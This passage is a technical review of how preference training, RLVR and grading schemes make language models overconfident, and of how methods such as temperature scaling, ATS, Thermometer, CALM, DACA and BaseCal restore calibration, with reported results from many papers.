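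Preference training can also directly affect how a model expresses confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tests whether reward models favor high stated confidence for its own sake. It takes responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better, and adds a line such as "Confidence: 9", drawing high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. It then compares two copies of the same response that differ only in this line.

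The reward models consistently rated a response higher when it came with a high confidence score, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. In another test, the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, and the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they had without the scores. The bias varied in strength between reward models and was weaker when the prompt didn't explain the confidence scale.

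A comparison of PPO runs in the same paper suggests that the bias reaches the tuned model. Ordinary PPO added no requests for a confidence score, so responses rarely contained scores for the reward model to favor. A second run added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning, the second run had a higher ECE on five of six question sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its ECE was 0.548, against 0.425 for ordinary PPO. The second run is also the one whose stated confidence averaged at least 0.98.

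The prompts alone don't explain the difference, because ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.399 with the same prompts and a reward model retrained to remove the bias. Average ECE across the six sets rose by 0.010 for Mistral 7B and by 0.048 for Llama. The Mistral run had a KL penalty five times as strong as Llama's and a learning rate one fifth as high, and both limit how far a biased reward can move a model.

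A bias of this kind raises stated confidence after both right and wrong answers. Suppose that before tuning, a model states a confidence of 10 after 50% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and states 5 otherwise. A bonus of r/β = 4 for stating 10 multiplies the odds of a 10 by about 55 in both groups. The model now states 10 after 98% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC of the stated number falls from 0.65 to 0.53. The probability of the token "10" is still higher after right answers, but a reader who sees only the stated number can learn almost nothing from it about whether an answer is right.

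In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar penalty on doubt expressed in words. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score 30 common ways of phrasing answers to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") at 0.82 and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") at −1.86.

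The RewardBench result fits the same account. Every response in that comparison included a confidence score, so the higher reward for a 9 than for a 2 may reflect a penalty for doubt rather than a bonus for confidence. Plain answers aren't neutral to readers either. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

The human judgments behind the reward model show a much smaller bias. In the preference datasets used to train it, hedging appeared in 4.47% of the chosen responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones. But the reward model's average score was 5.89 higher for plain answers than for hedged ones, which on the Bradley–Terry scale corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain answer wins. Some of this gap may come from the artificial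 replies, which look unlike most of the training data. Still, it suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate raters' slight preference against hedging.

The stage at which overconfident wording appears also points to preference training. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models hedged more often than they used emphasis, while the RLHF model used emphasis more often than it hedged. These biases affect wording and stated numbers, but they don't explain why a tuned model puts too much probability on one multiple-choice letter when the prompt leaves no room for hedging.

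### No credit for "I don't know"

Automatic grading can discourage a model from expressing doubt, even without human bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw on a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. If that chance is 5%, for example, the expected score is 0.05.

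Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring that penalizes confident errors more than admissions of ignorance.

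The lack of credit for abstaining doesn't by itself distort a model's probabilities for the answers. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" 40% and three answers 36%, 18% and 6%. If training removes the abstentions and scales up the three answers by the same factor, they become 60%, 30% and 10%, in the same proportions as before. A researcher who divides each letter's probability by the total for all letters would measure no loss of calibration, although users would now get an answer every time. Any sharpening among the answers comes from the other half of the grading scheme, which rewards the model for always choosing the most likely one. This argument only describes an incentive, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report no experiment on how strongly models respond to it.

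### Why RLVR can mix up right and wrong answers

The automatic checks used in RLVR don't take confidence into account either. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average; the original version also divides by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight responses are right, then without that division each right one has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, regardless of how confident the model was.

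*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the GRPO update widens the average confidence gap between right and wrong responses to the same question, where confidence is the average log-probability per token of a response. This average gap can grow even as the model gets worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones. For example, there might be two pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong. If the right response leads by 0.5 in both pairs, the average gap is 0.5 and both pairs are in the correct order. If it leads by 3 in one pair and trails by 1 in the other, the average gap rises to 1, but the second pair is in the wrong order.

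In Wang and colleagues' training runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, accuracy rose while the share of correctly ordered pairs of right and wrong responses steadily fell. The same happened with GSPO, a related algorithm that also computes advantages from rewards alone. They attribute the decline to sharpening, in which both right and wrong responses become more probable. That can't be the whole explanation, because equal gains would not change their order. Some wrong responses must have gained more than the right ones they were compared with. This damage varies by answer, so rescaling the confidence scores can't repair it.

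The mathematical result is also weaker than the paper's claim that GRPO "inevitably" works against calibration. It shows that GRPO's objective doesn't guarantee a better ranking, not that the ranking must get worse. The runs also left out the KL penalty, so they may show more damage to calibration than runs that use the penalty to keep the model close to its reference.

### What the damage looks like in one model

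Results from Xie and colleagues illustrate sharpening in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training ended with GRPO. They had the model answer TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and then asked it whether each answer was correct. They measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Confidence was below 0.1 for 25.0% of questions and at least 0.9 for 69.4%, with only about 6% in between, although only 54% of the answers were right. The scores still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.829), and sharpening predicts this combination of extreme values and a useful order.

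They then trained this model further in three separate ways, using the same data from seven tasks and the same number of steps. Averaged over the tasks, the results were:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT, which uses log loss, produced far better calibration than GRPO and DPO on the same data, which supports the argument from the training objectives. On average, GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although according to the paper's abstract both methods made confidence less reliable.

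DPO's effects varied by task, which the averages don't show. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, DPO raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.850. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it lowered the ECE from 0.069 to 0.047 but cut the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. The model's confidence on GSM8K had improved by ECE but had become much less useful for finding wrong answers.

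## Can a temperature adjustment restore calibration?

Temperature scaling often restores calibration when the labelled questions used to choose the temperature resemble those the model will be asked, but it works much less well when the labelled questions come from a different kind of task. It divides every logit by the same number T, so it can exactly undo training that has multiplied all the logit differences by the same factor.

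### Choosing T

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on questions with known answers. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to find.

The earlier example had 60 answers with confidence 0.95 (80% right) and 40 with confidence 0.70 (50% right). If each question had two options, confidence would depend only on the gap between the two logits, which would be log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first group and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in the second. The average log loss is 0.696 at T = 1 and is lowest, at 0.585, when T = 2.30. That temperature lowers the two confidences to 0.78 and 0.59, and reduces ECE from 0.17 to 0.047.

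Some error remains because the groups need different temperatures. The first would be perfectly calibrated at T = 2.12, while the second would need an infinite T to reach 0.50. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, at the best T, the average log loss on the labelled questions equals the average it would have if the model's adjusted probabilities were true. In the example, both averages are 0.585. A single temperature can satisfy only one such condition, so a group of answers can still be too confident or not confident enough.

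The log loss is provably a convex function of 1/T, with a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one labelled question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which would make the model completely certain. Fitting T on a small set of easy questions can therefore make overconfidence worse. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

Temperature scaling also works for closed models that return only probabilities, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

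Guo and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it reduced the ECE of one network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried giving each class its own factor, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. They concluded that miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number captured most of it. However, they assumed that the labelled and test examples came from the same distribution. That is reasonable for a classifier used for one task, but people use a chat model for many.

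### The answer stays the same, but the ranking can change

Dividing all the logits by a positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the model's chosen answer and its accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property in general.

Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong answer, because it doesn't change which answer the model ranks highest. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give the example of a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar. Google's T5 model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 after rounding. Fine-tuning on questions with candidate answers moved 0.83 of the probability to the right answer, "photosynthesis".

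It is easy to assume that temperature scaling also keeps different questions in the same order of confidence, and so leaves AUROC unchanged. That is true when every question has two options, because confidence then depends only on one logit gap, and dividing all the gaps by T keeps them in order. With more than two options, the order can change:

| Logits for the four options | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 5 |
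|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.711 | 0.332 |
| 2.5, 2.4, −10, −10 | 0.525 | 0.466 |

The model is more confident on the first question at T = 1 but on the second at T = 5. A higher temperature moves probability from the leading option to the others. In the first question, the three other options are equally likely, and all of them gain. In the second, one other option already has almost half the probability, and the remaining two are so unlikely that they gain little even at T = 5.

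Temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions because it can change the order in which questions are ranked by confidence. Relabelling confidence values, for example by replacing every 0.95 with 0.80, uses only the top probability and can keep that order intact.

### One temperature for several tasks

Temperature scaling improved the calibration of language models before RLHF was common. Jiang and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' confidence was often close to 0 or 1, whether or not their answers were right. Fitting the temperature on one group of question sets improved calibration on others.

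Kadavath and colleagues provided the first evidence that adjusting the temperature could restore a model's calibration after RLHF. In their experiment with Anthropic's RLHF model, the same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed calibration on all three evaluations. Under the sharpening account, RLHF would have raised the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5, and this temperature would undo that.

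Anthropic's earlier tests for gender bias showed a similar pattern, with an RLHF model scoring nearly the same as a base model run at a lower temperature. Two quite different measurements, calibration and gender bias, were therefore consistent with RLHF acting like a reduction in temperature.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one family of models. The paper presents the result in calibration charts without giving ECE values, so the size of the remaining error is unclear. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature adjustment can't correct.

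### A temperature for every token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* found that a single temperature improved calibration much less. It fitted T on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and tested it on exam and factual questions. For Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270.

The paper's proposed explanation is that only a few tokens in a response carry facts or answers, so a temperature fitted to the whole text mostly reflects the other tokens, which may need a different correction. Its own method, adaptive temperature scaling (ATS), therefore predicts a separate temperature for each token.

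ATS adds a small network, called a calibration head, to the frozen language model. The head takes as input the last layer's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. It outputs one number for each token position, and ATS multiplies all the logits at that position by the exponential of that number. The exponential is always positive, so the most likely token stays the same. MMLU questions are multiple-choice and each answer is a single letter, so ATS in effect applies a separate temperature to each question.

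The results for three chat models show large gains in most cases. All values are ECEs.

| Model | Test | Uncalibrated | One T | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
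| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

On TriviaQA, the single temperature did almost as well as ATS for Llama 2 13B Chat, and neither method helped Qwen much. Adding parameters doesn't help if they fit features of the tuning data that the test data doesn't share. Vector scaling, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own factor, raised the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU to 0.324.

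ATS also replaces log loss with a *selective smoothing* loss. If the model's most likely token matches the one in the dataset, the loss is

−(1 − α)·log p(correct token)

If it doesn't match, the loss is

−(α / |V|)·Σᵢ log p(i)

where the sum runs over all |V| tokens in the vocabulary and α sets the balance between the two cases. The second loss is lowest when every token has the same probability, so it always favors a higher temperature after a wrong prediction.

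Adjusting the temperature to reduce ordinary log loss can make a model more confident in a mistake. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.45, the correct one 0.40, and 15 others 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature to 2/3 raises the correct token to 0.44, which improves the log loss, but it also raises the wrong one to 0.53, because probability shifts from the unlikely tokens to both leading ones.

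The paper tested the parts of ATS separately on MMLU with Llama 2 7B Chat. A single temperature reduced ECE to 0.270. A separate temperature for each token reduced it to 0.226 when the head used log loss, and to 0.125 when it used selective smoothing, so more than two-thirds of the further improvement came with the change of loss. The comparison doesn't include a single temperature fitted with selective smoothing, so it is unclear how much of that improvement needs separate temperatures.

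The weight α also works as a general control on confidence. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 steadily lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.125, and raising it to 0.6 lowered ECE further, to 0.113. The paper uses 0.5 because 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA. The head was trained only on general instructions, but α was evidently chosen partly based on results on the test tasks.

The design of the head mattered less. A single linear layer reached 0.140, compared with 0.125 for the full version, which is one transformer layer of the kind Llama uses. The information the head needs is therefore fairly easy to extract from the hidden state. Training takes about six hours on one GPU, and the extra layer increased the time for a forward pass from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds.

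### Fitting T to the task

A single T worked much better in *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024), which also tested Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU. The paper fitted one T on labelled questions from 56 of the exam's 57 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. Average ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.119, a reduction of 54%. Fitting T on Alpaca GPT-4 had reduced ECE by only 9%. The two papers average ECE differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The earlier poor result seems to be due mainly to the data used to fit T.

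Thermometer addresses the case where a user has questions from a new task but no answers to them. A small network predicts a temperature from the language model's hidden state for each prompt, and the average of these predictions is the temperature for the whole task. The network learns from other tasks with labeled answers by minimizing the log loss its temperatures produce, with mild regularization toward a temperature of 1.

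For Llama 2 7B Chat, Shen and colleagues report these average ECEs on MMLU, on 23 tasks from BIG-bench, and on MRQA, a collection of question sets with free-text answers:

| How T was chosen | MMLU | BIG-bench | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.127 |
| One T from other tasks | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| T from the test task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

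For MRQA, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and adjusted the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

On MMLU, Thermometer closed almost three-quarters of the calibration gap between a temperature fitted on other subjects and one fitted with the subject's own labels. On BIG-bench, it did no better than a temperature fitted on other tasks, because the tasks differ more from one another and the right temperature is harder to predict. It did help on BIG-bench with FLAN-T5-XL, which had instruction tuning but no preference training. Its ECE was 0.078, compared with 0.121 for a temperature fitted on other tasks.

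The last row of the table slightly understates the error, because the same labels were used to fit T and to measure the error. Even so, an error of 0.062 on MMLU leaves little to correct. MMLU subjects have about 250 test questions on average. A perfectly calibrated model that got about half of 250 questions right, with the questions spread evenly over five bins, would have an ECE of about 0.056 by chance alone.

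Temperature scaling needs few labels to work well. On MMLU, Thermometer beat it only when the test subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. Temperatures that Thermometer predicted with the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions, which suggests that models in the same family need similar corrections.

Shen and colleagues also used Thermometer to set a separate temperature for each question, as ATS does on multiple-choice tests. This worked slightly less well than using one temperature averaged over the task. The best temperature may vary mostly between tasks, or the temperature predictions for single questions may be too noisy.

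Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) challenge ATS more directly in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with short free-text answers. For each question, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed a confidence for each group. A single T fitted separately for each dataset gave better calibration and discrimination than ATS.

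Lamb and colleagues argue that a head that sets a temperature for every token can lower its loss by fitting frequent words that carry little meaning, while a single T has to reflect the whole answer. They also fit the single T on data from the task at hand, which the ATS paper did not do. The gain in discrimination is possible because T changes both which answers the model samples and how much weight each receives.

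### When T comes from the wrong data

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* shows how much the fitting data can matter. It fitted T twice for each of four tuned models, once on multiple-choice exam questions and once on the original Alpaca instructions, and tested both temperatures on exam questions. The table gives the top-answer ECE, with the fitted T in parentheses. The last column is for CALM, the paper's own training method, using Alpaca.

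| Model | Uncalibrated | T from exam questions | T from Alpaca | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 (2.18) | 0.251 (0.53) | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 (1.42) | 0.095 (0.85) | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 (1.98) | 0.061 (1.48) | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 (6.44) | 0.274 (2.00) | 0.082 |

The temperature fitted on the exam questions more than halved the Tulu model's logits, while the one fitted on Alpaca nearly doubled them. Using the Alpaca temperature on the exam made Tulu, which was already overconfident, even more confident, and the same happened with Vicuna. For OLMo, the two temperatures were close enough that the choice hardly mattered.

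CALM tries to avoid this dependence by changing the model as well as its logits. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, and trains on two levels. The lower level fine-tunes the model to minimize log loss with those adjustments in place. The upper level changes the adjustments to increase the model's *entropy* (how evenly it spreads its probability) on held-out prompts. This lowers confidence without using the right answers, while the lower level is meant to keep the model accurate. Solving the lower level fully after every change would take too much compute, so CALM approximates it with 20 training steps.

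With Alpaca as the training data, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the four models. Mistral was one of the three, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Over three training runs with different random seeds, ECE averaged 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121) and 0.110 for Tulu (standard deviation 0.085). The results for Vicuna and OLMo were stable.

The comparison may also favor CALM. The learning rates were chosen for the lowest ECE, and the ECEs the paper lists for the chosen settings are identical to the final test results. If exam questions were used to choose them, CALM was tuned with information about the test task that was not used to set the Alpaca temperature.

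When CALM and temperature scaling both used exam questions, temperature scaling with a single T had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all four models. Its ECE was 0.022 for Tulu and 0.056 for Mistral, compared with 0.175 and 0.253 for CALM. Temperature scaling took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours.

CALM normally adjusts each token separately. When it used a single multiplier and offset trained on Alpaca, Mistral's ECE on the exam was 0.314 instead of 0.082. The paper attributes the difference to errors that vary between answer options, which a single adjustment can't correct. But one number fitted on exam questions corrected most of Mistral's error without reducing accuracy, which undercuts that explanation. The adjustment trained on Alpaca probably failed because it had the wrong value.

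### Even and uneven sharpening

If one temperature works across several tasks, as T = 2.5 did for Anthropic's model, post-training has probably sharpened the model's probabilities by about the same amount on all of them. If each task needs its own temperature, the sharpening may have been uneven, or the base model may already have needed different temperatures and passed those differences on to the tuned model. Fitting a temperature to each model on each task would separate the two explanations.

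A good ECE after scaling doesn't prove that the original probabilities have returned, so the Brier score is a useful second check.

The damage to calibration seems to be uneven, because correcting it requires temperatures that depend on the input. Some methods predict these temperatures successfully, which suggests that the hidden state still contains information about where confidence is too high. Thermometer provides clearer evidence of this than ATS. On MMLU, it used the same labelled subjects as the single T from other tasks and nearly the same loss, so its advantage (0.078 against 0.119) must come mainly from the hidden state. However, it predicts only how overconfident the model is on a whole subject, which is useful when no labels are available but doesn't identify which answers in that subject are wrong.

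Where labels are scarce, the base model offers another way to set the temperature, since its confidence can stand in for the missing answers.

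## Can the base model's confidence correct the tuned model?

The base model's confidence can often correct the tuned model on multiple-choice questions, because the base model's probabilities can replace the answer key when choosing a temperature. The correction is less reliable on free-text questions. In tests on models that reason at length before answering, the base model's confidence was nearly useless.

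### A temperature without an answer key

Luo and colleagues developed DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), which runs both models on a set of unlabeled questions. Let p be the base model's probabilities for the options and z the tuned model's logits. The simplest version chooses the temperature T that minimizes the average KL divergence KL(p ‖ q), where q = softmax(z/T). Only the part −Σᵢ pᵢ·log qᵢ depends on T. Ordinary temperature scaling minimizes the same expression with p set to 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so this version is temperature scaling with the base model's probabilities as soft labels.

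### The disagreement problem

This simple version fails when the two models often choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the tuned model prefers A, with logits of 2 and 0, while the base model gives A a probability of 0.3. To match the base model, the tuned model would have to give A a probability below 0.5, but no temperature T can change which option is more likely. Raising T only moves both probabilities closer to 0.5, so the match keeps improving as T grows, and the best T is infinite.

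With more than two options, the best T for such a question can be finite. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, a paper by a different group, give the exact condition. The best T is finite only if the average of

Σᵢ pᵢ·zᵢ − (1/k)·Σᵢ zᵢ

over all the questions is positive, where k is the number of options. In other words, the base model must on the whole favor options with above-average logits in the tuned model. Take a question where the tuned model's logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The models disagree, but the first term is 2.63 and the second is 1.475, and the best T is about 1.4. The DACA paper states that T becomes infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than 1/k. That holds for two options but not here, where 0.2 is below 1/4.

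A finite T can still be too high. When both models choose the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so a calibrated base model's confidence is also a fair estimate for the tuned model. When they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to an answer the tuned model didn't choose. Suppose a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time and the tuned model 70%. If the tuned model's confidence matched the base model's, it would average 60%, ten percentage points too low.

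DACA therefore fits T only on questions where the two models choose the same answer, then applies it to all questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, compares the two approaches on MMLU using the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Matching the base model on every question lowered ECE from 10.8% to 10.3%, while DACA lowered it to 7.8%.

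### How close DACA comes to using labels

For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, DACA reduced the average ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 9.7%. Scaling with labels did worse because each subject's temperature was fitted separately on a small validation set. With so few questions, a full set of probabilities is probably a less noisy target than a single right answer. Part of the remaining 8.6% is sampling noise, which is expected on MMLU's small subjects.

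On larger datasets, the two methods often gave similar results. For Llama 3 70B on MedMCQA, DACA lowered ECE from 19.8% to 3.5%, compared with 3.6% using labels. On MathQA, a set of math word problems, DACA gave Qwen2.5 14B a lower ECE than labels did (2.8% against 5.2%) but a worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213). For a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, ECE was 7.5% with DACA and 3.0% with labels.

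DACA largely removed the ten-point rise in ECE that followed DPO in Tulu 3. With DACA, ECE on MedMCQA was between 4.6% and 6.0% at every stage of post-training, and the Brier score was 0.212 or 0.213. On this test, DPO seems mainly to have distorted the scale of the model's confidence, which a single number could correct.

Other results are less favorable. The Dual-Align paper reports these ECEs on MMLU:

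| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | T from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The last column shows that a good temperature existed for each of the three models. DACA came fairly close to it for Qwen but was far off for Gemma.

Discarding disagreements may be part of the reason. In the SupportCal experiments, the median tuned model disagreed with its base model on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. Restoring about half of these questions lowered ECE, but restoring nearly all raised it again. Disagreements tend to raise T, so DACA's temperature is probably a little too low on average.

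SupportCal keeps all the disagreements but weights each one. It divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer by the base model's probability for its own first choice, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in one or more other base models. For example, if the base model gives its own choice 0.40 and the tuned model's choice 0.36, the ratio is 0.9. If the average ratio in the other base models is 0.8, the question gets a weight of 0.72. If the base model instead gives the two choices 0.90 and 0.03, the weight is close to zero.

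Across 12 tuned models on MedMCQA, this lowered the average ECE to 5.07%, from 6.65% with DACA and 31.9% before any correction. Across seven models on MathQA, it lowered ECE from 7.79% to 5.70%.

Dual-Align handles disagreements between the two models by comparing how their preferences among the options develop across layers. It measures these preferences by applying the output layer to the hidden state at every layer. The preferences stay similar throughout when the models' final answers agree, but split sharply at some intermediate layer when they don't. Dual-Align adds a second loss that compares how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split. Like DACA and SupportCal, it produces only a single T.

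### A low ECE with little information

DACA can also handle free-text answers by asking each model whether the tuned model's answer is correct and treating "Yes" and "No" as two options. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2%, which looks like one of the method's best results.

However, the corrected Brier score was 0.252 and the log loss was 0.698, both slightly worse than the 0.25 and 0.693 that a constant confidence of 50% would score. DACA had apparently flattened the probabilities until they gave almost no information about which answers were right. Even after correction, all six models in this test scored worse than a constant 50% on both measures. Their ECE fell because their confidence moved toward the middle of the range.

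### Correcting GPT-4o with another company's model

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used small base models from other companies. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 7.0%, and its Brier score improved from 0.216 to 0.148. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B worked nearly as well, with ECEs of 7.8% and 8.0%. The same three models lowered the ECE of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, from 20.5% to about 7%.

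These results can't show that GPT-4o recovered anything it had lost, because Gemma has none of GPT-4o's knowledge. The method works because two models are equally accurate on the questions where they choose the same answer, whoever trained them. A calibrated outside model can therefore estimate how often the shared answers are right, which is the same information labelled questions would provide.

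The result shows that much of GPT-4o's calibration error on this exam came from a distorted confidence scale. DACA changed only one number, so any ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from GPT-4o's own probabilities. But the experiment gives no evidence about how well calibrated GPT-4o's base model was.

Another weakness is that DACA fits T on questions where GPT-4o agrees with a much smaller model. These are probably easier than average, but DACA applies the same T to harder questions too. The paper gives no result for GPT-4o with a temperature fitted on labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7.0% a better T could remove. It may not be able to remove all of it, because no temperature changes the confidences of exactly 1.0 that GPT-4o sometimes returns.

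### Scoring the tuned model's answer

DACA uses the base model only to set a temperature. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tuned model's confidence altogether, so it can work directly with free-text answers.

The first version, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the base model the question together with the answer that the tuned model wrote. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to each token:

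c = (1/n) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

ReEval doesn't change the tuned model's answer. It also avoids DACA's disagreement problem, because it has the base model evaluate the answer the tuned model gave. If the base model would have answered differently, it usually gives the tuned model's answer a low probability. This is useful when the base model is right, but it makes confidence too low when only the tuned model is right.

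ReEval has to run the base model on every answer. The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids this cost by learning to convert the tuned model's final hidden state h into the base model's. It runs both models on the same questions and answers, then finds a matrix W and a vector b that minimize the average of

‖W·h_tuned + b − h_base‖²

After this training, Proj passes the converted state through the base model's output layer, U, to obtain token probabilities:

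c = (1/n) Σₜ softmax(U·(W·h_tuned,ₜ + b))[yₜ]

where h_tuned,ₜ is the state from which the tuned model predicts token t. Training used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and no correct answers.

The loss must account for both the length and the direction of the hidden state. Lengthening the state scales up all the logits, as lowering the temperature does. When Tan and colleagues used a loss that compared only directions, ECE on TriviaQA rose to between 0.50 and 0.61.

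### Where BaseCal works and where error remains

Tan and colleagues tested tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B on MMLU and on four datasets that ask for short written answers (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD). The table gives the ECEs for Llama.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Proj | ReEval | T from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
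| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, both versions came close to the result with labels. On Natural Questions, they removed slightly less than half the error, leaving an ECE of about 0.25. Across all three models and five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.186 with Proj and 0.164 with ReEval.

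Temperature scaling with labels gave an average ECE of 0.087, but labels can probably do better. On MMLU it left ECEs of 0.226 for Qwen and 0.171 for OLMo, while DACA reached 0.070 and 0.056 on the same models without labels. DACA also changes only the temperature, so better temperatures existed for both models.

Part of the remaining error probably comes from using average token probability as confidence. Suppose a wrong name has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.99. The first token is unlikely, but once it is chosen, the other two are almost certain to follow. The average is 0.68, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.09. A base model can therefore be well calibrated on each token while the average of those probabilities is far too high for the whole answer.

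*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, supports this explanation. It found that base models were "remarkably well-calibrated" on open-ended questions when confidence came from sampling repeated answers and grouping them by meaning. So the error that remains after BaseCal doesn't necessarily mean that the base model is badly calibrated on these questions.

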